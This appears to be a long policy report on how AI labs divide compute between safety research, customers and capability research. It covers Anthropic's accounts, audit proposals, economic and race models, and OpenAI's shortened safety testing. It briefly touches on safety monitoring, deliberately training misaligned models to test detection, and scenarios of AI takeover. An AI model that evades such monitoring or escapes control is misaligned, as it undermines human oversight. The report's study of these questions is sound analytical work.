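OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The match with the 2023 pledge is a coincidence. Monitoring is a safeguard, and a lab could use a lot of compute on it while doing hardly any research into why models misbehave. Anthropic described its methods in detail so that other labs could measure the same things (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Comparing Anthropic fairly with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would require each lab's safety share of the same kind of total, with work classified by the same rules.

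### Could a lab spend a third on safety?

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, but the 6% is a share of research compute, while a budget also pays for staff. Safety research may need more staff and less compute than other AI research, so a lab could in principle give it 6% of research compute and still spend a third of its research budget on it.

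Anthropic's accounts show that this can't be true at Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026 the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and $1.7 billion on staff. If 73% of the compute bill was for research and development, as in the estimate above, that was $7.2 billion, of which 6% is about $0.4 billion. Even if every employee had worked on safety, including the lawyers and the sales team, safety would have received $2.1 billion of the $8.9 billion spent on staff and on compute for research and development, or about 24%.

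Anthropic therefore couldn't reach a third by reassigning staff. It would have to give safety research many more chips or spend much less on chips for capability research. A third isn't necessarily the right amount, since Bengio and colleagues were arguing about priorities, not estimating how many chips safety researchers could use well. A lab that moved that much compute all at once would probably waste some of it, because researchers need time to design experiments worth running at that scale.

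### What counts as safety research?

Much of the work that makes models safer also makes them more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. OpenAI described it in 2023 as a current technique for aligning AI, and it also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. A lab could accurately classify the same training run as either safety work or product development.

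The Superalignment team's plan had the same problem. One part was a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to check the answers. That would help keep a very capable model under control, but it would also help a lab build one. Another part was to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether the team's methods caught them, which has much less obvious commercial value. The plan's goal was to build an automated alignment researcher, which would probably be good at other kinds of AI research too. Even if OpenAI had delivered every promised chip, a skeptic could have argued that a good part of the 20% was capability research.

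This overlap also affects policy. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that commits a fixed share of its compute to safety research before anyone knows how well that research will work. In his economic model, committing early does little harm unless the safety work also advances capability.

People who want to slow AI development have tried to define capabilities work strictly. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set out what a definition has to achieve. If a regulator or an agreement limits the compute that labs spend on "capabilities activities," AI progress should slow substantially, even if companies rename or reshape their projects to escape the limit. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on whether a project counts as a capabilities activity, whether or not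 they agree about how useful it is.

Westover and Sheffield exempt some of a lab's work from their limit on capability research, including what they call "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development." They would consider dropping those two exemptions if it proved too hard to judge what qualifies. Counting everything a lab does as capability research would be the easiest definition to enforce, but they reject it, partly because it would leave labs no compute set aside for safety and partly because outside access to models spreads power and information. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research escape the limit. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible.

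Dean and Larsen take the same approach, counting compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when the work also improves safety. This includes running experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and using models internally to help with any of these.

These rules suit a limit on capability research, because a lab that wants to cheat will label capability work as safety research. They work less well for measuring how much safety research a lab does. Suppose a lab reports using 6% of its computing power for safety research, and two-thirds of that goes to work that also improves its models. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, its safety share would be 2% for the same research. Ignoring small projects could also remove much of a 4% safety share, though it would hardly change a capability share of 60% or 70%.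 A lab that wanted to inform the public would do better to report mixed work as a separate category.

### How outsiders could check

Compute is easier to check than most things that happen inside a lab because chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and log their activity. Wheatley reports that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

The most developed proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and argues for slowing it. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are used as the company claims and that the company has no hidden chips. The group's main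 aim is to make limits on AI research enforceable, but the same reports would show how much compute safety research gets. Lifland describes his confidence in the arguments as "medium."

Dean and Larsen turn the idea into a procedure. A company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log includes who owns it, how long it ran on each type of chip, the code and data it used, and any other jobs it started. For a customer's request, the log includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the company will train on the result. The company doesn't store the text of a request if it has agreed not to keep that customer's data.

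The company then converts time on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the jobs into categories. An AI system does part of the sorting and people do the rest. They also estimate how much compute sits idle, for instance because chips are broken or newly installed. Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
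| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research and development with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |

The numbers are invented but seem realistic. Research with minimal effect on capabilities gets 4 of the 68 points for all research and development, or 5.9%, almost exactly Anthropic's figure.

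Next, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, chip conversion rates and estimated errors. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it did not classify as capability research. The company draws the sample in proportion to compute, so larger projects are more likely to be included. If a tenth of the compute in these projects was really capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If only a fiftieth was, the chance would fall to 45%. Someone would still have to recognize the project as capability research from the company's own description.

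Finally, an independent auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements have consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated law.

They don't think the basic version could reliably verify a slowdown, because a limit would give companies a strong motive to get around it. Executives could lie, or employees could hide work from them. A company's reports could also become misleading without anyone deciding to deceive, for example if it moved work to computers outside the system or classified borderline projects in its own favor.

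Dean and Larsen think that, with additional measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. (This figure is unrelated to Anthropic's 6%.) If they mean 6% of all compute, that would be accurate enough to check a limit on capability research, which takes 64% in their example, but not to measure safety research, because the error could exceed its entire 4% share. An auditor who cared mainly about safety research would do better to examine those projects directly, since there are fewer of them and a lab has less reason to hide them.

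Auditors would also need permission to publish what they find. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That worry is reasonable, and it would apply even more to a log of every experiment.

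Anthropic plans to go further and embed evaluators from several outside organizations, who would monitor figures like the compute shares and have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests another way to deal with secrecy. It describes the distribution of compute as relatively easy for companies to track and recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps releasing only totals for the whole industry. Companies would have less reason to object, but an industry total would conceal which lab gave safety research the least. A single lab's share reveals much less to competitors than a log of its experiments, and Anthropic was willing to publish its share.

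## Who should give up computing power for safety research, customers or capability research?

A lab can give safety research more chips this month only by taking them from customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that compares the two. In his baseline, customers should give up the chips if they can use the research chips once the lab no longer needs them. If they can't, capability research should give some up too. Using Anthropic's 2026 accounts, he concludes that the chips should come from capability research in either case. These answers depend on guesses about danger and about how much customers value extra computing power, so the model is more useful for identifying disagreements than for resolving them.

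### The model

Gan divides a lab's compute into a share x for capability research, a share s for safety research and a share i for customers. Each chip has one use at a time, so x + s + i = 1. The baseline is x = 50%, s = 5% and i = 45%.

The model covers a period in which AI speeds up its own development. It begins when AI can take over a lab's programming (capability F = 0) and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts (F = 1). At the baseline shares this takes 18 months. Capability grows at the rate

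dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x × K is the compute that goes to capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of research when the lab's best model has capability F. This productivity rises tenfold over the period because stronger models make research faster. The exponent ε describes how strongly the pace of research responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, which makes the pace proportional to the square root of research compute, so halving x slows research by about 29%.

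The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. The hazard is roughly the chance of this happening in a given month if it hasn't happened already:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

h(F) is danger that builds up with time, because a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions or to help someone misuse it. k(F) is danger that comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is risky however slowly a lab does it. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Every 0.69 units of S halve the hazard.

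Safety knowledge grows each month by 0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)], where s is the share of the lab's compute spent on safety research. At the baseline share of 5%, half of the learning needs no compute set aside for safety, since a lab learns something just by studying the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of s. If the lab doubles safety research from 5% to 10% of its compute, it learns only about 21% faster.

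Gan assumes that customers get value in proportion to the square root of the compute that serves them, multiplied by the quality of the models, which also rises tenfold. He imagines a regulator who chooses the shares of compute that make a catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers can't lose more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The lab can't reach any level of capability more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake it. In his main results, only the limit on lost services matters, since no plan delays the lab by more than five and a half months.

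### Moving five points to safety

Suppose the lab doubles safety research to 10% of its compute and keeps it there for the whole period.

If the lab takes the five percentage points from customers, their share of computing power falls from 45% to 40%. The value of their services falls to √(40/45), or 94.3%, of what it was, a loss of 5.7%, or about one month's worth of service. Capability research stays on schedule.

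If the lab takes the five percentage points from capability research, that share falls from 50% to 45%, and research initially runs at √(45/50), or 94.9%, of its previous pace. The lab finishes only about 18 days late, because it has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. Customers keep their 45%, but they wait longer for better models and for the chips that the lab will free up when it finishes capability research.

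The table follows both choices through Gan's equations. Lost services are a percentage of what customers would have received in the 18 months.

| | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, safety and customer shares | 50%, 10%, 40% | 45%, 10%, 45% |
| Month in which the lab finishes | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Services lost if customers can use the freed chips | 5.7% | 10.8% |
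| Services lost if they can't | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Probability of catastrophe (75% at the baseline) | 65% | 63% |

Slowing capability research reduces the danger slightly more, by two points, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new level of capability. For that extra reduction, customers lose almost twice as much service if they can use the freed chips, but almost no additional service if they can't.

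### The 63.5% threshold

The answer therefore depends on what happens to the research chips after the lab finishes. Gan assumes that capability research then stops. Customers' share stays at 45% if none of the freed chips can serve them and rises to 95% if all of them can. Customers are the better source of extra safety compute if their share ends up above 63.5%, and capability research is the better source if it ends up below that.

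He calculates this threshold for a lab that has already taken as much computing power from customers as the limit allows, leaving 50% for capability research, 14.8% for safety and 35.2% for customers. Raising customers' share from 35.2% to 63.5% would make their services 34% more valuable. If customers would gain more than 34% from finishing, they lose too much with each month of delay.

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool," which suggests that most research chips could serve customers. But the company also warns that if its needs change, it may be left with infrastructure poorly suited to them.

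The assumption that capability research stops is harder to accept. A company with competitors would probably keep trying to improve its models after they passed the top experts, unless a law or an agreement prevented it. Customers would then receive fewer of those chips than in the 95% case.

### Why early safety research does more

If the lab gives safety research a constant 14.8% of its compute, the probability of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the lab does more of the safety work early, with the same total loss to customers. In the best plan Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share falls in steps to 5% when capability is halfway to its endpoint. Capability reaches that point late, around month 15, because progress is much faster at the end.

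Safety knowledge gained early lowers the risk at every later stage, while knowledge gained in the last month protects only that month. Customers also lose less if their computing power is cut early, because the models are weaker then and the lab has fewer chips to serve them.

Another part of the advantage comes from the model's questionable assumption that safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. Under this assumption, researchers learn as much from using a third of a small cluster as from using a third of one eight times its size. If learning grew with the square root of the amount, that part of the advantage would disappear. Safety researchers may also learn more from strong models than from weak ones. By Gan's calculation, waiting could make sense only if they became more than three times as productive over the period.

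A real lab couldn't make such a jump overnight, because it would need to find people with enough good experiments to use a third of its chips.

Under this plan, also giving the regulator the power to cut capability research adds little. It lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point, even if the chips this frees can't be used to serve customers.

### Where the probabilities come from

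The fall from 75% to 51% depends on assumed numbers and isn't a forecast. Nobody has measured either the danger or the rate at which safety research reduces it. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that proposed verified compute reports. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability to 40%, a figure from the same example. If the starting probability is 25%, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14%.

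The threshold in the comparison between customers and capability research stays at 63.5% whether the starting probability of catastrophe is 5% or 90%. The size of the benefit depends much more on the assumptions. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are the same, the probability starts at 98%, and giving safety a constant 14.5% of computing power lowers it to 97%. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the lab finishes. If the danger continues at full strength and fades only as safety knowledge grows, the same policy leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

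### Why Anthropic's accounts change the answer

At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that once capability research has more than 64% of compute, the next chip for safety research should come from capability research, regardless of what customers can use later.

Suppose the lab in the five-point example instead gives 68% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 27% to customers. Taking five points from capability research now slows it by 3.7% at first, instead of 5.1%. Taking them from customers reduces their services by 9.7%, instead of 5.7%. The same cut does more damage when the share is small, and Anthropic was already short of capacity for its customers.

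The 73% also includes free users, safety research and Anthropic's everyday use of its own models, though. If these took more than nine of the 73 points, capability research would be below the 64% line. Safety research probably takes about four points, going by Anthropic's estimate for one week in July, so free users and everyday internal use would only need to take more than about five.

The total also leaves out the cloud companies' own chips that run Claude. If including them would still raise Anthropic's compute by about a quarter, everything other than serving paying customers took about 58% of the larger total, which is again below the line. Anthropic can't move those chips to safety research, but they also serve customers, which makes a cut to the company's own service less serious.

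Anthropic is therefore too close to the threshold for us to settle the question from its accounts. The accounts do show how little computing power safety research could gain from customers. If customers use 27% of computing power, the 11.5% limit on lost services would give safety about six extra percentage points, compared with almost ten in the baseline.

### How much compute do customers get?

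Estimates of the customer share range from about a fifth to a half. The table shows the estimates Gan collects and the shares assumed in the two proposals. For the Epoch AI estimates, it shows the share left after research and development.

| Lab and period | Customer share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 25% | Epoch AI estimate of spending |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | Epoch AI estimate |
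| Anthropic, 2025 | About 40% | Epoch AI estimate of spending |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At most 38% | Company accounts, paying customers only |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | Company accounts, paying customers only |
| Example lab | 19% | Invented by Dean and Larsen |
| Baseline lab | 45% | Assumed by Gan |

Part of the conflict comes from definitions. The two figures for Anthropic in 2025 nearly agree, and free users could explain the gap. Spending also doesn't match chip use exactly, because Anthropic pays much more for some chips than for others.

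The rest looks like a real difference between companies and years. OpenAI's customer share seems to have doubled from 2024 to 2025, while Anthropic's fell in 2026 even though its revenue rose sharply. Gan's 45% fits OpenAI in 2025 fairly well but is too high for Anthropic in 2026, so no single baseline could represent both labs for long.

Theory doesn't provide a reliable benchmark either. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, a lab generally needs the least compute to reach a given level of performance when it uses about as much for training as for inference. A lab that followed this rule and also ran many experiments would have less than half of its compute left for customers. How much less depends on how much compute the experiments use, and there is no obvious right amount.

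### What else could change the answer

Anthropic's shares are only one reason to depart from the baseline. The table shows how the threshold changes when Gan varies one assumption at a time. A higher threshold strengthens the case for taking chips from capability research.

| Change to the baseline | Threshold | Who should give up the next chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on whether freed chips can serve customers |
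| Capability research has 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research has 35% | 46.6% | Customers |
| The pace responds weakly to compute (ε = 0.3) | 98.2% | Capability research |
| The pace is proportional to compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
| Value to customers grows with the fourth root of service | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Value to customers grows with service to the power 0.75 | 42.9% | Customers |
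| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% | Capability research |

Other researchers' estimates of how strongly the pace responds to compute mostly support the middle answer. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model with an exponent of 0.45. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes a period of rapid AI self-improvement about five times as fast, or an exponent of roughly 0.7. Both exponents are between 0.31 and 0.85, the range in which Gan's answer stays the same.

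The value that customers place on extra service matters more, and the evidence on it conflicts with the baseline. The baseline's square root implies that a 1% price cut would raise use by 2%, but the short-run estimates Gan cites for language models put the rise at just over 1%. Those estimates imply that customers get very little from the last chip that serves them, so losing it would do little harm, but the harm would grow quickly with each further cut. In the model, this raises the threshold so much that capability research should give up chips in every case. Customers may respond more strongly to prices over several years, and Gan describes the square root as a choice, not an estimate. Even so, the short-run estimates seem a better reason to slow capability research than Anthropic's accounts.

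Two kinds of pessimism about safety research lead to opposite answers. If safety researchers mainly need time and extra chips would help them little, capability research should give up the chips, because slowing it gives them more time. If safety research hardly works at all, a slower schedule mostly leaves dangerous models in use for longer, so customers should give up the chips. OpenAI's Superalignment team repeatedly asked for more compute, which suggests that extra chips do help with some safety work, but nobody knows how much they reduce the danger.

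### One lab and a well-informed regulator

The model has one lab and represents its competitors only by the 12-month limit, so they don't respond when the lab slows down, and they create no danger of their own. In reality, a lab that cut capability research by itself might only let a less careful company finish first.

A rule for all the leading US labs would avoid part of this problem. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that American labs have room to slow down. He estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a comparable Chinese one, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On those figures, the US lab could cut its research compute by about 70% before its pace fell to its rival's. This assumes the rival can't steal or copy the US lab's work, and Parrack doubts that the labs are secure enough to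 prevent that.

Gan's regulator can also see how the lab uses every chip and can enforce the shares. No regulator can see this today. Anthropic says it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload," so it may not always have a breakdown by use itself.

Even a regulator who saw every chip might struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Gan considers a case in which each unit of safety compute advances capability by the same amount as a fifth of a unit of compute used for capability research. A regulator who had to set fixed shares without knowing this could end up with a probability of catastrophe almost six percentage points higher than necessary. The regulator would be too cautious about requiring safety research, because it would delay the lab less than the regulator thought. When safety work has no effect on capability, uncertainty about how productive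 it is raises the probability of catastrophe by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### Capping capability research

Dean and Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, would take much more compute from capability research than Gan's model does. In their illustration, a lab cuts capability research and development from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises customers' share from 19% to 51%. Research with minimal effect on capabilities, which includes safety research, and safeguards that check for misuse each rise from 4% to 11%. Safety research roughly triples, but customers get about 70% of the reallocated compute.

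Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

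Gan's equations give a similar figure. If capability research fell from 64% to 15% at the start of an 18-month period, the lab would finish about nine months late. The agreement is only weak support, because Gan took much of his baseline from the same group and the two delays start at different points.

The group's earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), went further. It suggested requiring labs to spend, for example, at least 70% of compute on customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Labs would have to publish almost all the code and results of their safety research, so a lab that hid capability work there would be giving that work to its competitors.

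A lab could also slow down by using only older models in its own research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, rates a compute cap as about as good as this delay or slightly better. Elifland and romeo would ideally combine the two, because the cap works immediately and the delay has more lasting effects.

SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would do both from April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that it applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous 12 months.

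### More for customers, slower development

In a shortage, a lab that puts customers first may take chips from safety research. If it takes them from capability research instead, customers and safety researchers can both have more, but new models arrive later. Under a cap on capability research, OpenAI would probably have had spare chips when it stopped selling its $200 plan, although some might have been unsuitable for serving customers.

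On the square-root assumption, raising customers' share of compute from 19% to 51% would increase the value of their services by about 64% with the same models. Cutting capability research from 64% to 19% would initially slow it by about 45%. Customers would benefit at first but lose later, when they would be waiting for models they could otherwise already have been using.

This gives people with very different aims a reason to support the same policy. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, policy should encourage companies to move resources elsewhere, including to inference and new applications so that more people benefit from existing AI.

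Leicht (2026) reports in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move compute from research to inference. The cynical explanation, Leicht notes, is that Meta is better at distributing mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. A company in that position would give up less by moving compute than Anthropic or OpenAI would, so its support is weak evidence that they would agree.

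Leicht also warns that limits on compute look easy to get around, which is why the AI Futures Project wants outside auditors to verify how labs use their chips.

### Revenue and future growth

In Gan's model, total compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab does, but in reality customers pay for much of that growth. If Anthropic had taken five percentage points of its compute from paying customers in the first half of 2026, and its revenue had fallen in proportion, it would have lost about $3 billion. The actual loss would probably have been smaller, because the company could have turned away its least profitable customers first. Still, it would have had less to spend on chips the next year, including chips for safety research.

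A cap on capability research has the opposite problem, since serving more customers could help a lab buy more chips. Suppose a lab cuts capability research from 64% to 15% of its compute, and its total compute doubles every six months. After a little more than a year, it has as much compute for capability research as before the cut, though it is still behind where it would otherwise have been.

A fixed cap may therefore delay progress more than permanently slow it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks AI can complete as growing at a rate proportional to the growth of compute. If that is right, a one-time cut sets a lab back, but progress then returns to its previous rate. To keep development slow, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap or limit the total number of chips.

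The accumulated chips would also become a danger if the rule collapsed. Forethought makes this argument against a different AI Futures Project plan, in which the US and China stop improving AI software around 2030 but keep building data centers. Total compute could grow a hundredfold by 2033. If the deal then broke down, Forethought calculates that AI would improve itself about 25 times as fast as it would have without the buildup. A lab under a cap would have a smaller version of the same problem, because it could immediately more than quadruple its capability research by moving from 15% back to 64% of its compute.

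### More use, more risk

Customers' use of AI can be dangerous too. In Gan's model, the hazard depends on how capable AI systems are and how long they exist, but not on how much people use them, so doubling a lab's customers doesn't make it more dangerous. This is implausible for misuse, because more requests give criminals more opportunities, and it may also be wrong for agents that act on their own.

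Wider use could also bring forward some of the harms that make people want a slowdown. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* lists social instability from mass unemployment as one possible reason to slow down. Giving businesses more than twice as much AI would do little to prevent that instability, even if the models improved more slowly.

Customers might also use the extra service for AI research. Lifland warns that a lab could secretly use its released models, or another company's, for capability research. A cap that covered only the lab's internal work would not limit this research.

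Dean and Larsen deal with part of the problem by having safeguards grow with customer use. In both versions of their illustration, the lab spends about a fifth as much compute on checking for misuse as on serving customers. This should help against people who misuse a model, but it does nothing for workers who lose their jobs to a model that works as intended.

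## Does competition to release products shorten safety testing?

Competition has probably shortened safety testing at OpenAI. In 2024 the company tested its GPT-4o model in a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. In 2025 people testing its o3 model said they had days, compared with six months for GPT-4. Google published its test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro late but said it had run the tests on time. There is no evidence in any of these cases that a lab released a model after a test had found it too dangerous.

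### The basic race model

Labs racing each other can take risks that none of them would take alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; also published as a journal article in 2016) presents the standard model of this effect.

In one model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level enters this probability, because the other teams never finish.

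A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose neither of two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time. Its AI fails one time in ten, but its payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or 0.54. The rival has the same incentive, and once it follows, either team can gain by cutting again. For example, when both are at 0.8, a team that cuts to 0.7 raises its payoff from 0.40 to 0.42.

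Teams stop gaining from safety cuts at 0.5, where a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. At 0.5, the winner has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed safe.

With n teams, the teams stop cutting safety at a level of s = μ/(e × n), where μ is how much capability varies between teams and e is how much they mind losing. If the formula gives 1 or more, they choose complete safety. Two teams with μ and e both at 1 choose a safety level of 0.5. If they mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), both choose complete safety. If capability instead varies half as much (μ = 0.5), cutting corners is more likely to decide the race, and safety falls to 0.25. With five teams and both values at 1, safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

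The race is more dangerous when the teams know their capabilities. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each of the two teams knows its own capability, or if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half its capability, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. Real labs publish benchmark scores with their major releases and have a fair idea of who is behind.

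*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were losing. They also considered what their opponent had done in the previous round. An experimental game can't show how a company with legal and reputational concerns would behave, but it suggests that careful people may become less careful when they fall behind.

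### What changes when second place pays

In the basic model, competition is a single race with one winner. In practice, labs release new AI models every few months, and the company in second place can still earn billions of dollars. A disaster could also come from a lab that isn't in the lead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) changes both assumptions. In its model, each lab chooses how much compute to put into capability research. A head start improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it, and every lab that loses still has a valuable business. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

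Adding labs still makes the race more dangerous. The figures for Armstrong and colleagues assume μ = 1, e = 1 and teams that know nothing about capabilities.

| Labs in the race | Chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues | Chance of disaster, Gan | Compute for capability research, Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 11% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 81% | 95% |
| 5 | 80% | 81% | 95% |

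The two sets of probabilities are close by coincidence, since both depend on numbers the researchers chose. Gan adjusted the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose 50%, and he kept the 75% he had assumed in his one-lab model.

In his model, three labs that had to follow one rule maximizing their joint profits would wait another month for a small reduction in risk. A racing lab would require a reduction 33 times as large before waiting that long. About nine-tenths of that requirement comes from the fear of losing the prize. Most of the rest comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing lab requires a reduction about seven times as large.

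The models differ on what happens when one lab slows down alone. In Gan's model, if one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three follow the rule. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful, though they also find that more firms mean more speed and less safety, because each firm divides limited resources between the two. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving carefully, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The commitment has to be convincing because a lab can easily announce that it will take its time and then not do so.

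In the same model, firms may keep racing even when they expect the result to be bad for them. Each would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives ask for regulation of a technology they are spending billions to build.

### When firms choose between testing and launching

None of those models treats testing as a separate step. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release a product now or test it first. The first to release gets a larger share of the market. If a product turns out to be unsafe, the firm can withdraw it, but some harm has already happened.

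If tests are perfect, releasing early teaches two competing firms nothing that a test wouldn't, and both would wait if they acted together. When they act separately, a large enough first-mover advantage makes both release untested products. Sometimes each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait, but both release early because each expects the other to do so.

Competition can also have the opposite effect. If tests are imprecise and the two products are similar, each firm can learn about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's, so it has a reason to let the rival release first. Choi and colleagues find that as products become more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from rushing, to waiting for each other, to waiting regardless of competition.

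So competition should shorten testing most when being first is valuable and the danger seems moderate, which is probably how most lab managers saw chatbots in 2024. It is less clear how much being first is worth, because business customers can often switch labs quickly. A lead might not last, but a lab that releases late can lose customers.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The procedure was meant to detect catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

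A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed the main facts but said that a week was enough to complete the testing. He called the timing "squeezed" and said that the team had afterward decided not to do it that way again. The team had held practice runs for weeks and arranged for human testers in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work.

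The same team member said that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o. This was a sensible precaution, and it makes the story less damning than the party alone would suggest. It also shows how fixed the launch date was, because a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI released but not when.

This is the clearest case of a launch date overriding a safety concern, since managers kept the date despite employees' complaints that testers had too little time. The employees were not reporting a danger they had found, and they expected the model to pass.

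### o3, April 2025

After releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would allow more time for safety testing. Less than a year later, the *Financial Times* reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3, a reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. GPT-4's testers had six months. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester blamed customer demand as well as competition: "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." The tester also said that testing was more thorough when the technology was less important, according to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*.

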